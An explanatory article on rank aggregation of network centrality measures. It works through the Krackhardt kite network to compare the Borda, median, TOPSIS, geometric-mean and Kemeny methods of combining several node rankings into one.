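# Rank aggregation: combining several node-importance rankings into one ordering

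## Why combine several rankings of the same nodes?

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same items into one. In voting theory, the items are candidates and each voter ranks them. Biologists use rank aggregation to merge lists of genes that different research methods put in different orders. In network analysis, the items are nodes, and each ranking orders them by some notion of importance.

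A network consists of nodes, such as people, airports, proteins or banks, and links between pairs of nodes, such as friendships, flights, chemical interactions or loans. Analysts often want to know which nodes matter most, for example to decide whom to vaccinate first or to identify a bank whose failure would bring down others. They usually use a centrality measure, a rule that gives each node a number meant to express its importance, and then rank the nodes by that number.

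Shvydun (2025) catalogues over 400 measures of node importance in *Zoo of Centralities* and reports that more than forty new ones appear each year. Some are old measures under new names, or give exactly the same ordering as an older one. Many others rank nodes differently, and Shvydun doubts that a best one exists, because a node's importance depends on the shape of the network and on the process that runs over it.

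### Six common measures

$N$ is the number of nodes, and $a_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise.

Degree, the simplest measure, counts a node's links: $d_i = \sum_j a_{ij}$. In *Network Centrality Metrics Based on Unrestricted Paths, Walks, and Cycles*, Luhtala, Kuikka and Kaski (2025) divide this count by $N-1$, the number of neighbours a node could have, which makes degrees comparable across networks of different sizes without changing the order of the nodes. Degree measures only direct contact, so five links to poorly connected nodes count as much as five links to well-connected ones.

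Closeness measures how near a node is to all the others in the network. It is defined as $C(i) = (N-1)/\sum_{j \neq i} d(i,j)$, where $N$ is the number of nodes and $d(i,j)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$. This is one divided by the node's average distance to the others, so a node with high closeness can reach the rest of the network in few steps.

Betweenness measures a node's control over traffic. The betweenness of node $i$ is the fraction of shortest paths between two other nodes $s$ and $t$ that pass through $i$, summed over every such pair: $b(i) = \sum_{s,t} \sigma_{st}(i)/\sigma_{st}$, where $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(i)$ is the number that pass through $i$. A node with very few links can score high if it is the only bridge between two parts of the network.

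Eigenvector centrality makes a node important to the extent that its neighbours are important: $x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j a_{ij}x_j$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix $(a_{ij})$. Each score depends on other scores, so a simple way to find them on most connected networks is to start every node at 1, then repeatedly replace each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores and rescale until the proportions settle.

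PageRank, which Google's founders devised for web pages, is related to this idea. A walker follows a random link out of the current node with probability $\alpha$ (usually 0.85) and otherwise jumps to a node picked at random. A node's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run: $p_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha\sum_j a_{ji}\,p_j/d_j$, where $a_{ji}$ marks a link from $j$ to $i$ and $d_j$ is the number of links that leave $j$. Because each node splits its score among its outgoing links, a link from a page with thousands of them adds little to the score of the page it points to. PageRank is most useful when links have a direction. On a connected network with undirected links, and without the random jumps, it is proportional to degree.

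The k-shell number, or core number, is found by removing nodes in rounds, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Critical Nodes Identification in Complex Networks*. The first round removes every node with a single link, then any nodes this leaves with a single link, and so on until none remain. These nodes get the number 1. The next round removes nodes with two remaining links in the same way and gives them the number 2, and the rounds continue until the network is empty. A high number means that a node sits deep inside a densely connected core. The procedure is fast, but it gives every node in a shell the same number, and a shell may be large.

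### The Krackhardt kite

In 1990 David Krackhardt, a social network researcher, introduced a network of ten people and 18 links to illustrate how centrality measures differ. The links below follow the source code of NetworkX (2025), a Python library for network analysis, and the closeness and betweenness values come from its worked example, *Krackhardt Centrality*. Each betweenness value is the person's sum of fractions divided by 36, the number of pairs that the other nine people form.

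| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre | Beverly, Carol, Diane, Fernando | 4 | 0.529 | 0.023 |
| Beverly | Andre, Diane, Ed, Garth | 4 | 0.529 | 0.023 |
| Carol | Andre, Diane, Fernando | 3 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Diane | Andre, Beverly, Carol, Ed, Fernando, Garth | 6 | 0.600 | 0.102 |
| Ed | Beverly, Diane, Garth | 3 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Fernando | Andre, Carol, Diane, Garth, Heather | 5 | 0.643 | 0.231 |
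| Garth | Beverly, Diane, Ed, Fernando, Heather | 5 | 0.643 | 0.231 |
| Heather | Fernando, Garth, Ike | 3 | 0.600 | 0.389 |
| Ike | Heather, Jane | 2 | 0.429 | 0.222 |
| Jane | Ike | 1 | 0.310 | 0.000 |

Seven of the ten, from Andre to Garth, form a dense cluster with Diane in the middle. Heather, Ike and Jane make up the kite's tail, which connects to the cluster through Fernando and Garth.

Diane has the most links, six out of a possible nine, but they are all inside the cluster. She is two steps from Heather, three from Ike and four from Jane, so her distances add up to 15 and her closeness is 9/15, or 0.6. Fernando has only five links, but one goes to Heather, so his distances add up to 14 and his closeness is higher, at 9/14, or 0.643. Heather has only three links, but every path between the seven people in the cluster and the two people beyond her passes through her. Those paths connect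 14 of the 36 pairs of other people, which gives her the highest betweenness in the network, 0.389.

Sorting each column gives three rankings, with semicolons between the levels:

- Degree: Diane; Fernando and Garth; Andre and Beverly; Carol, Ed and Heather; Ike; Jane.
- Closeness: Fernando and Garth; Diane and Heather; Andre and Beverly; Carol and Ed; Ike; Jane.
- Betweenness: Heather; Fernando and Garth; Ike; Diane; Andre and Beverly; Carol, Ed and Jane.

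Luhtala and colleagues remark that the kite graph is known for having no node that ranks first by more than one of degree, closeness and betweenness. Ike's position also changes a lot, from next to last by degree and closeness to just behind Fernando and Garth by betweenness.

The other measures would add less in this case. Eigenvector centrality gives the same ranking as degree, except that it puts Heather below Carol and Ed instead of tying her with them. The k-shell procedure sorts the ten people in the kite into only three levels. It removes Ike and Jane in the first round and Heather in the second, and the remaining seven all share the number 3.

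Rankings can conflict for reasons other than the use of different measures. An analyst may apply a single measure to several layers of a network, such as the friendships and the working relationships in one organization. Several judges may each rank the same people. Someone who distrusts the data may add and delete a few links at random, many times, and rerank the nodes each time.

### Why not pick one measure, or average the numbers?

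One could object that if measures capture different things, it makes more sense to choose the one that fits the purpose than to combine them. Luhtala and colleagues describe the standard measures as suited to some applications and unsuited to others. For someone who wants to know whose absence would split the kite in two, betweenness is the right measure, and mixing in degree would only make the answer less clear.

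The objection seems right when the purpose is that clear, but often it is not. An analyst may not know how a rumour or a disease travels through a particular network, or may care about both reach and control. Tavassoli (2018) starts from this problem in *Analyzing Centrality Indices in Complex Networks*. A single measure may overestimate some nodes and underestimate others, so the question is how to use several together.

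The obvious way to combine the measures is to add their values, which requires putting them on a common scale. On the kite, the choice of scale changes the winner. If we add each person's degree (divided by nine), closeness and betweenness, Fernando and Garth lead with 1.430 each, ahead of Diane with 1.369 and Heather with 1.322. If we first divide each measure by its largest value, so that its leader gets exactly 1, Heather moves from fourth place to first with 2.433, just ahead of Fernando and Garth with 2.429. Neither scaling is wrong. Tavassoli found similar effects in social, communication and air-transport networks, where some nodes stayed near the top or bottom whatever the choices, while others were highly sensitive to the method of scaling or aggregation.

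Rank aggregation avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the nodes, so rescaling that keeps the order cannot affect it. But it discards the sizes of the gaps. Before the division by 36, Heather's betweenness is 14, Fernando's is 8⅓ and Ike's is 8. The ranking does not show that the gap between Heather and Fernando is much wider than the gap between Fernando and Ike.

### Comparing rankings pair by pair

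The rankings to be combined are called the input rankings, and together they form the profile. If some rankings count for more than others, the profile also includes their weights. The kite's profile has three input rankings of equal weight. An aggregation method returns a single ordering, called the combined ranking.

Two nodes tie when a ranking places them at the same level. The kite has two kinds of ties. Swapping Andre with Beverly, Carol with Ed, and Fernando with Garth leaves the pattern of links unchanged, so any measure that depends only on the links gives both members of each pair the same score, and they tie in every input ranking. Other ties are coincidences. Diane and Heather both have a closeness of 0.600 because their distances to the other nodes, though quite different, add up to 15 in each case.

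Much of rank aggregation compares two nodes at a time. The majority margin of node $a$ over node $b$ is the number of input rankings that put $a$ above $b$ minus the number that put $b$ above $a$. A ranking in which they tie contributes nothing. Fernando ranks above Diane by closeness and betweenness and below her by degree, so his margin over her is 2 − 1 = 1. Heather's margin over Carol is 2, because they tie on degree and Heather ranks higher on the other two measures. The margin between Diane and Heather is 0, because Diane ranks higher by degree, Heather ranks higher by betweenness, and they tie on closeness.

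The Kendall distance compares two whole rankings. It is the number of pairs of nodes that the two rankings put in opposite order. Take degree and closeness on the kite. Ten nodes make 45 pairs, but most of them need no checking, because only Diane and Heather change places relative to anyone else:

- Diane is above Fernando and Garth by degree and below both by closeness, which makes two pairs.
- Heather is below Andre and Beverly by degree and above both by closeness, which makes two more.
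- Heather ties with Carol and Ed by degree, and with Diane by closeness. A tie is not an opposite order, so these three pairs count for nothing.

The distance is 4 between the degree and closeness rankings, 7 between closeness and betweenness, and 12 between degree and betweenness, so betweenness is the outlier.

Going from degree to betweenness by way of closeness gives a distance of 4 + 7 = 11, one less than the direct distance of 12, although a detour should never be shorter than the direct route. This happens because of ties. Degree and betweenness put Diane and Heather in opposite orders, which adds a point to the direct distance, but closeness ties them, so the pair adds nothing to either leg of the detour. A common fix is to add half a point for any pair that is tied in just one of the two rankings. The three distances then become 5.5, 8.5 and 14, and the detour is no longer shorter.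 The choice of convention doesn't affect which strict ordering (one without ties) is nearest to the inputs, because a tied pair in an input adds the same amount to the total distance of every strict candidate.

### Summary or estimate

People combine rankings with two different aims, which are easy to confuse. The first is to summarize the inputs fairly. The input rankings are then the only information available, like votes in an election, and the combined ranking should represent them as well as a single ordering can. One can test this using the input rankings alone, for instance by adding up the combined ranking's Kendall distances to them, or by checking that it respects any order on which they all agree.

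The second aim is a better estimate of influence. The assumption is that some nodes really do have more influence than others, and that each measure is an imperfect clue to which ones. Testing the combined ranking therefore requires evidence other than the rankings being combined. Researchers often simulate an epidemic starting at one node, repeat the simulation many times, and use the average epidemic size as a measure of that node's influence.

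Estimating a node's importance also requires deciding what it is important for. Chen and colleagues separate the search for nodes that spread something widely from the search for nodes whose removal damages the network, and the two searches could easily favour different people on the kite. Removing Heather cuts Ike and Jane off from everyone else, whereas removing Diane leaves the network in one piece. But an infection that starts with Diane can directly reach six people, while one that starts with Heather can directly reach three.

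An outlying ranking should also be treated differently depending on whether the aim is a summary or an estimate. On the kite, the degree and closeness rankings are similar, while betweenness is far from degree. A combined ranking that mostly follows degree and closeness works as a summary, since they are two of the three inputs. As an estimate it may be badly wrong, because degree and closeness could be similar simply because they respond to the same features of the network, and betweenness could better indicate the kind of influence the analyst cares about.

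## How does the Borda method combine rankings?

The Borda method gives every node points for its position in each input ranking, adds up the points and sorts the nodes by their totals. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer who wanted a better way to hold elections. He presented his ideas to the French Academy of Sciences in June 1770, and his *On elections by ballot* appeared in the Academy's volume for 1781.

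Borda objected to elections in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. In his example, 21 voters choose among A, B and C. A wins with eight votes because the other 13 voters split their votes, with seven for B and six for C. But all 13 rank A last, so A would lose 13 to 8 against either B or C alone.

Borda proposed that each voter rank all the candidates. Last place earns one point, the next place up earns two, and so on. When his 21 voters fill in complete ballots, C gets 47 points, B 42 and A 37, which reverses the original order.

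For $m$ strict rankings of $N$ nodes, let $r_k(i)$ be the position of node $i$ in ranking $k$, with 1 at the top. The usual modern version gives a node one point for each node below it:

$$B(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \bigl(N - r_k(i)\bigr).$$

Last place now earns 0 instead of 1, which lowers every total by $m$ and leaves the order alone.

The Borda method treats the steps between adjacent positions as equal. Borda argued that a ballot with A first, B second and C third gives no reason to think B is closer in merit to A than to C. That is reasonable if only the ballot is available, but it works less well for centrality measures, because the analyst has the scores and can see that some gaps are much wider than others. A better defence of equal steps in a network is that gaps in degree and betweenness have no common unit.

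Borda also reached his totals by a second route, in which voters hold a separate election for each pair of candidates and each candidate's votes are added up across those elections. C gets 13 votes against A and 13 against B, for a total of 26. B gets 21 and A gets 16. The gaps between the candidates are the same as before, because a voter who ranks a candidate above two others votes for that candidate in two of the pairwise elections. The Borda ranking can therefore be computed from the pairwise counts alone.

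### Ties, and the result on the kite

Centrality measures often produce ties, which Borda's formula does not cover. Gärdenfors (1973), in *Positionalist Voting Functions*, gives a version that does. In each ranking, a node's score is the number of nodes below it minus the number above it:

$$S(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \bigl(\text{below}_k(i) - \text{above}_k(i)\bigr).$$

In a strict ranking this equals $N + 1 - 2r_k(i)$, so each step down lowers a node's score by two points instead of one, and the order of the totals stays the same. Tied nodes neither gain nor lose points from each other. Gärdenfors points out that letting tied nodes share the points for the positions they occupy gives the same combined ranking. For example, two nodes tied for first place among ten would share 9 and 8 points, receiving 8.5 each.

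On the kite, the scores are as follows.

| Node | Degree | Closeness | Betweenness | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando, Garth (each) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Diane | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Heather | −3 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Andre, Beverly (each) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ike | −7 | −7 | 3 | −11 |
| Carol, Ed (each) | −3 | −4 | −7 | −14 |
| Jane | −9 | −9 | −7 | −25 |

Each column adds up to zero over the ten people, because whenever one person gains a point from a comparison, someone else loses one.

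Fernando and Garth win because they are near the top of all three rankings, although they lead only one. Diane and Heather each lead a ranking but rank lower in the other two.

A node's Borda score is also the sum of its majority margins over all the other nodes. Diane and Heather have a margin of 0 against each other, so Diane's lead must come from their margins against the other nodes. The biggest difference is that Diane ranks above Andre and Beverly on all three measures, while Heather ranks above them on only two.

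Ike has a higher total than Carol and Ed, even though both rank above him on two of the three measures, degree and closeness. They are only slightly above him on those two, and he is far above them on betweenness. Placing him above them is a mistake if a majority of the measures should settle the order of two nodes, but not if a large difference in position should count for more than a small one.

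### Other conventions for ties

Instead of averaging, an analyst can give all tied nodes the best position in the tie, as in a race where two runners share second place and the next one is fourth. The analyst can also give them all the worst position, which means counting only the nodes below them. The choice affects the order on the kite, where using best positions moves Carol and Ed above Ike.

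It matters more when a measure produces large ties. Suppose we add the k-shell number as a fourth input ranking. Seven of the ten people share its top level, Heather comes next, and Ike and Jane share the bottom. The table shows the sum of each person's positions in the four rankings, so lower is better.

| Node | Best position | Average position | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando, Garth (each) | 6 | 10.5 | 15 |
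| Diane | 10 | 13.5 | 17 |
| Heather | 18 | 19.5 | 21 |
| Andre, Beverly (each) | 16 | 20.5 | 25 |
| Carol, Ed (each) | 22 | 27.5 | 33 |
| Ike | 31 | 31.5 | 32 |
| Jane | 37 | 38.5 | 40 |

Best positions put Andre and Beverly above Heather, and worst positions put Ike above Carol and Ed. Average positions do neither.

On the first three measures, Heather leads Andre and Beverly by a total of five places, whichever convention we use. In the k-shell ranking she is one level below them, but the number of places she loses depends on the convention. With best positions, the seven people at the top are all first and she is eighth, so she loses seven places and falls behind. With average positions, they are all fourth and she loses four places. With worst positions, they are all seventh and she loses only one.

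Gärdenfors describes another option, counting the levels below a node instead of the nodes below it. The k-shell ranking has three levels, so it can separate two people by at most two points, while the degree ranking has six levels and can separate them by up to five. This convention gives coarse measures less influence, which may be sensible, but the analyst should know about it. With the original three measures, it also makes Diane and Heather tie.

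Average positions seem the best default for tied nodes. With them, reversing every input ranking also reverses the combined ranking, as one would hope. Gärdenfors notes that this can fail when tied nodes all get the minimum number of points. Even with averaging, a large tie can still distort the result. Adding the k-shell ranking to the profile moved Ike from above Carol and Ed to below them.

A related problem arises when an input lists only the top 100 nodes. One proposal is to divide the remaining points equally among the unlisted nodes, which treats them as tied for last place. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, warn that any way of scoring unlisted items gives undesirable results in some cases.

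### Why average position?

For strict rankings, sorting by Borda score is the same as sorting by average position. The resulting order is as close as possible to the input rankings if we measure closeness by squared differences in position.

Let $\pi(i)$ be the position of node $i$ in a candidate for the combined ranking. We want to minimize

$$D(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(r_k(i) - \pi(i)\bigr)^2.$$

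If $\pi$ does not have to be a ranking, each node can be given any number. The best number for each node is then its average position, $\bar r(i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k r_k(i)$, as *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) shows by setting the derivative to zero. These averages are usually fractions, so they must still be converted to positions from 1 to $N$.

To see which positions are best, split the total into two parts:

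$$D(\pi) = \sum_{k,i} \bigl(r_k(i) - \bar r(i)\bigr)^2 + m\sum_i \bigl(\bar r(i) - \pi(i)\bigr)^2.$$

The first part measures how much the inputs disagree and does not depend on $\pi$. In the second part, the sum of $\pi(i)^2$ is also fixed, because every strict ranking uses each position once. An optimal $\pi$ therefore maximizes $\sum_i \bar r(i)\,\pi(i)$.

Suppose node $a$ has a better average position than node $b$, so $\bar r(a) < \bar r(b)$, but the candidate places $a$ below $b$, so $\pi(a) > \pi(b)$. Swapping them increases the sum by $(\bar r(b) - \bar r(a))(\pi(a) - \pi(b))$, which is positive. A swap can therefore improve any candidate that isn't sorted by average position, so the best candidate sorts the nodes this way. Nodes with equal averages can go in any order.

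The same proof works when the inputs contain ties, with tied nodes given their average position, because only the candidate ordering has to be free of ties. For the kite, the result is the order in the first table, with either order allowed within the pairs Fernando and Garth, Andre and Beverly, and Carol and Ed.

This result also has a statistical version. It treats the rankings as noisy copies of a true ranking, where the probability of a copy falls exponentially with its total squared difference from the truth. *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance* (2022) explains that, under this model, the Borda ranking is the true ranking most likely to have produced the copies. Centrality rankings fit the model poorly, since degree and closeness are exact calculations of two different things, not noisy measurements of one. The squared-difference result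 still holds for them because it doesn't depend on how the rankings were produced.

The method is also fast. Dwork and colleagues describe its running time as linear, meaning that it grows in proportion to the size of the input. With ten rankings of a million nodes, the computer adds up ten million positions and sorts one list of totals. If the input consists of centrality values, it must first sort the nodes by each measure, which takes on the order of $mN\log N$ steps for $m$ measures and $N$ nodes. Calculating the measures usually takes longer than combining them, especially for betweenness, which requires shortest paths from every node.

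### Unequal steps and the median

The Borda method is one of many positional scoring rules. Such a rule assigns points $w_1 \geq w_2 \geq \dots \geq w_N$ to the positions, gives each node the points for its position in each ranking, and sorts the nodes by their totals. In the Borda method, the points drop by the same amount from each position to the next. In a top-heavy rule, the largest drops are near the top. The extreme case gives one point for first place and none for any other position, which is the voting system Borda wanted to replace.

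On the kite, that extreme rule puts Diane and Heather joint first with one point each. Fernando and Garth, who tie for first on closeness, get half a point each, and the other six people get nothing. A milder rule, which Nauru uses to elect its parliament, gives $1/p$ points for position $p$. When tied nodes share their points, it produces the same order as Borda here. If position $p$ gets $1/p^2$ points instead, Diane wins with 1.13, ahead of Heather with 1.11 and Fernando and Garth with 0.99.

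The steeper the rule, the more it favours a node that excels on one measure over one that does fairly well on all of them. A steep rule makes sense if the analyst will protect only a few nodes and doesn't care about the order of the rest. The most extreme rule seems hard to defend for centrality measures, because a node that came second on every measure would score nothing.

Another option is to sort by the median position instead of the average. The median minimizes the total absolute difference from the node's positions, so being six places off adds six to the total instead of its square, 36. Dwork and colleagues show that if the nodes' medians are the numbers 1 to $N$, each used once, they give the ranking with the smallest total absolute difference from the inputs.

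Some medians usually coincide, but one can still find the best strict ranking by assigning nodes to positions. Putting node $i$ in position $p$ adds $\sum_k |r_k(i) - p|$ to the total distance from the input rankings, and standard algorithms find the complete assignment with the smallest total in time polynomial in $N$. This is manageable, but much slower than adding up Borda scores.

When tied nodes share their average position, the kite's median ranks are 2.5 for Fernando and Garth, 3.5 for Diane and Heather, 5.5 for Andre and Beverly, 7.5 for Carol and Ed, 9 for Ike and 10 for Jane. Ike is ninth by degree, ninth by closeness and fourth by betweenness, and his median would still be 9 if he were first by betweenness. This helps when one ranking is mistaken, but Ike's higher betweenness rank reflects a real feature of the network, since he is Jane's only connection to everyone else.

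### Combining the values instead

All of these rules ignore the size of the gaps between nodes. Methods that combine the values keep this information, but they require a choice about how a gap on one measure compares with a gap on another. When the values are summed, a change of scale can move Heather from fourth place to first, as we saw earlier.

TOPSIS, a method from decision analysis, uses distances instead of a sum. It scales each measure and treats every node as a point whose coordinates are its scaled values. It then constructs an ideal point from the highest value on each measure and a worst point from the lowest values. If $d^+_i$ is the distance from node $i$ to the ideal point and $d^-_i$ the distance to the worst point, the node's score is

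$$T(i) = \frac{d^-_i}{d^+_i + d^-_i}.$$

The score is 1 for a node that is best on everything and 0 for one that is worst on everything.

TOPSIS usually divides each measure by the square root of the sum of its squared values. On the kite, this puts Heather first with 0.75, ahead of Fernando and Garth with 0.66 each and Diane with 0.48. Ike comes next with 0.47, well above Andre and Beverly. Betweenness varies much more from person to person than closeness does, and this scaling preserves the difference, so betweenness has the most influence on the distances. If we instead stretch each measure to run from 0 to 1, Fernando and Garth lead with 0.76 each and Heather has 0.69, so the TOPSIS ranking still depends on how the measures are scaled.

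Oliva, Esposito Amideo and colleagues (2020) use ratios to get around it in *Aggregating Centrality Rankings*. They wanted to identify the central London Tube stations that most need protection. Their model has 50 stations and 178 directed links, each weighted by average travel time in seconds, and they combine eight measures.

For every pair of stations and every measure, they calculate the ratio of the two stations' values. They then look for a single set of scores $w_i$ whose ratios fit all of these as well as possible. If $x_k(i)$ is the value of station $i$ on measure $k$, they minimize

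$$\sum_k\sum_i\sum_j \left(\ln\frac{x_k(i)}{x_k(j)} - \ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}\right)^2.$$

Oliva and colleagues solve this as a system of linear equations. The solution gives each station a combined score equal to the geometric mean of its values, up to a common factor. For each pair, the best value of $\ln(w_i/w_j)$ is the average of the log ratios over the $m$ measures, and setting $w_i = \bigl(\prod_k x_k(i)\bigr)^{1/m}$ achieves this for every pair at once.

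This improves on a plain sum in one respect, because the scale of each measure doesn't affect the ranking. Measuring travel time in minutes instead of seconds would divide the affected values by a constant, which changes no ratio and therefore no ranking. On the Tube network, in-degree, which here means the total travel time on the links into a station, runs from 155 to 1,089, while closeness runs from 0.003 to 0.007. Closeness would therefore have almost no effect on a plain sum.

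The logarithm also limits the influence of very high values. Waterloo has a hub score (a measure of how strongly a station links to important ones) of 0.192, and the next highest is 0.073. If we divided by the maximum, every other station's scaled hub score would be below 0.4. With the geometric mean, Waterloo comes fourth overall, behind Green Park, Oxford Circus and the combined Bank and Monument station.

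The method's weakness is that a single value of zero makes the combined score zero. London Bridge and Marylebone have a betweenness of zero in this model, so their combined scores are zero, even though London Bridge has the fifth-highest hub score of the 50 stations. Strictly, the method requires positive values, since zero has no logarithm. Adding a small constant to each value avoids this, but the result then depends on the constant.

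In London the zeros may not have done much harm, because both stations are also low on several other measures. The problem is clearer in the kite, where multiplying each person's degree, closeness and betweenness gives Carol, Ed and Jane the same score of zero, although Jane has lower degree and closeness than the other two. Under Borda, a node that ranks last on one measure loses only a limited number of points.

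Oliva and colleagues report that their combined ranking has a correlation between -0.1 and 0.1 with each of the eight original rankings, and conclude that no single measure explains it. They calculate correlation as the share of station pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. Their table of values does not support such low correlations, since the correlation with betweenness is about 0.64 among the 20 stations with the highest combined scores. The degree measure is also odd, because links are weighted by travel time and a station therefore gets a higher degree for being further from its neighbours.

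### When the nodes are the voters

So far, the measures have been the voters and the nodes the candidates. In *Voting for Centrality*, Brandes, Laußmann and Rothe (2022) apply the Borda method with the nodes as both voters and candidates. Each node ranks every node except itself by how close it is in the network, with ties for equal distances. Adding up the scores from these ballots, using Gärdenfors's formula, gives a new centrality measure.

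Other voting rules give other measures. If each node gives one point to every node in its top level, and every node has at least one link, the points go to its neighbours and each node's total is its degree. Brandes and colleagues also define a measure based on Copeland's voting rule, which scores a node by the number of other nodes it would beat in a two-way vote minus the number it would lose to.

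On the kite, Borda voting by the nodes gives Fernando and Garth 27 points each, Diane 19, Heather 11, Andre and Beverly 2 each, Carol and Ed −6 each, Ike −24 and Jane −52. The order is almost the same as when we combined the three measures, but Ike is now well below Carol and Ed. His high position in the earlier count came from betweenness, but these ballots depend only on distance. For each of the seven people in the cluster, only Jane is further away than Ike.

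The two uses of Borda are easy to confuse because both produce what could be called a Borda ranking of the nodes. In the first, the analyst chooses the voters by deciding which measures to include, while in the second the network itself determines who votes.

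## How does the Kemeny method combine rankings?

The Kemeny method looks for the ordering that disagrees with the input rankings on as few pairs of nodes as possible. The mathematician John Kemeny (1959) proposed it in *Mathematics without Numbers*, an article in the journal *Daedalus*. If the input rankings are $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and $d$ is the Kendall distance, a Kemeny ranking is a strict ordering $\pi$ that makes

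$$K(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} d(r_k, \pi)$$

as small as possible.

When the input rankings have no ties, $K(\pi)$ is also the total number of adjacent swaps needed to turn every input into $\pi$, as Peters (2026) explains in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. Dwork and colleagues compare the Kemeny ranking to a median, the point with the smallest total distance to a set of points. Borda, which sorts by average position, is closer to a mean.

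The definition doesn't include a method for finding the best ordering. Even ten nodes have 3,628,800 strict orderings, but we don't need to try them all for the kite.

### The cost of overriding a majority

Suppose $n_{ab}$ input rankings put node $a$ above node $b$, and $n_{ba}$ put $b$ above $a$. A combined ranking with $a$ above $b$ disagrees with $n_{ba}$ inputs about this pair, and one with $b$ above $a$ disagrees with $n_{ab}$. Any combined ranking therefore has at least $\min(n_{ab}, n_{ba})$ disagreements about the pair. It has exactly that many if it follows the majority, and going against the majority adds the majority margin, $|n_{ab} - n_{ba}|$.

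Adding this up over all pairs gives

$$K(\pi) = \sum_{\{a,b\}} \min(n_{ab}, n_{ba}) \;+ \sum_{\substack{a \text{ above } b \text{ in } \pi \\ m_{ba} > 0}} m_{ba},$$

where $m_{ba} = n_{ba} - n_{ab}$ is the margin of $b$ over $a$. Madarasi (2026) proves this identity in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. The first sum is a fixed cost, the same for every ordering, so only the second matters to the choice. It is the total margin of the majorities that the combined ranking overrides. Overriding a majority of one is cheap, and overriding a unanimous verdict costs as much as there are inputs.

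The method therefore needs only the majority margins, as Borda does, but it uses them differently.

### Reversing arrows

We can draw the margins as a directed graph. Each node is a point, and whenever a majority puts $a$ above $b$, we draw an arrow from $a$ to $b$ and label it with the margin. Pairs with a margin of zero get no arrow.

We can write the nodes in a column, in the order of a candidate ranking. Arrows that point down agree with the candidate, and arrows that point up are majorities that it overrides. Reversing all the upward arrows makes every arrow point down, so no cycles remain. Conversely, if reversing some set of arrows removes every cycle, we can arrange the nodes so that all the arrows point down, and this arrangement overrides exactly the majorities we reversed. Finding a Kemeny ranking therefore means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total majority margin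 whose reversal removes every cycle. Computer scientists call this the feedback arc set problem, and it is hard in general.

If the graph has no cycles, no arrows need reversing. Any ordering that follows all the arrows is then optimal, and $K(\pi)$ equals the fixed cost.

Madarasi shows that this is guaranteed for strict inputs when more than two thirds of them agree on the order of every pair. If more than two thirds put $a$ above $b$ and more than two thirds put $b$ above $c$, then more than a third do both, and so put $a$ above $c$. Fewer than two thirds can then put $c$ above $a$, so the order that more than two thirds agree on must be $a$ above $c$. With only three inputs, the condition requires all three to agree on every pair.

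### The result on the kite

The kite doesn't meet that condition, but its majorities form no cycle. The table shows the margin of the person in each row over the person in each column, calculated from the NetworkX values for degree, closeness and betweenness. Fernando and Garth, Andre and Beverly, and Carol and Ed share rows because each pair has the same margins.

| | Fernando, Garth | Diane | Heather | Andre, Beverly | Carol, Ed | Ike | Jane |
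|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando, Garth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Diane | −1 | – | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Heather | −1 | 0 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Andre, Beverly | −3 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Carol, Ed | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ike | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | – | 3 |
| Jane | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | – |

No number above the diagonal is negative, so every arrow points down if we list the people in this order. The Kemeny method puts Fernando and Garth first, then Diane and Heather, Andre and Beverly, Carol and Ed, Ike, and finally Jane.

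Four pairs have a margin of zero: Fernando and Garth, Diane and Heather, Andre and Beverly, and Carol and Ed. Each pair can go in either order without changing the total Kendall distance, so there are $2^4 = 16$ equally good strict orderings, each with a total distance of 12. Eleven of those points come from pairs on which the measures split two to one, and the last comes from Diane and Heather, whom degree and betweenness put in opposite orders.

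The Borda ranking differs in two ways. It places Diane above Heather, which the Kemeny method allows but doesn't require, and it places Ike above Carol and Ed. The second difference overrides two majorities with a margin of 1, so the Borda ranking has a total Kendall distance of 14. The Borda ranking does better by Borda's own standard, the total squared difference in position, which is 64 for the Borda ranking and 70 for the same ranking with Ike moved below Carol and Ed.

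### Should Ike rank above Carol?

Degree and closeness rank Carol above Ike, while betweenness ranks them the other way round. The Kemeny method follows the two-to-one majority and places Carol above Ike, because this order is compatible with the majorities for the other pairs.

The table shows how Ike gets ahead of Carol under Borda. Carol loses to Diane, Andre and Beverly on all three measures, a margin of −3 each time. Ike loses to each of them by only 1, because he ranks above them on betweenness. That gains him six points on Carol, but he loses three in the other comparisons, including two for losing to Carol herself. Under Borda, his results against other people count as evidence of how far ahead of Carol he is on betweenness.

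Voting theorists have argued over this kind of case since the eighteenth century, when the Marquis de Condorcet defended majority comparisons against Borda's points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates. C beats B by 11 votes to 10 and also beats A and D, so the Kemeny method puts C first. Borda puts B first, with 44 points to C's 38, largely because all 21 voters prefer B to D while only 14 prefer C to D. According to the encyclopedia, the debate is still unsettled, with Mathias Risse and Steven Brams among Condorcet's defenders and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among Borda's.

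For centrality measures, the choice of the Kemeny method seems to depend on whether the number of places between two nodes carries information. It may not. In a network with many nearly identical nodes, a tiny difference in closeness centrality can separate two nodes by hundreds of places, and a method that counts places will give that difference far too much weight. The Kemeny method is safer there because it uses only which node each measure ranks higher.

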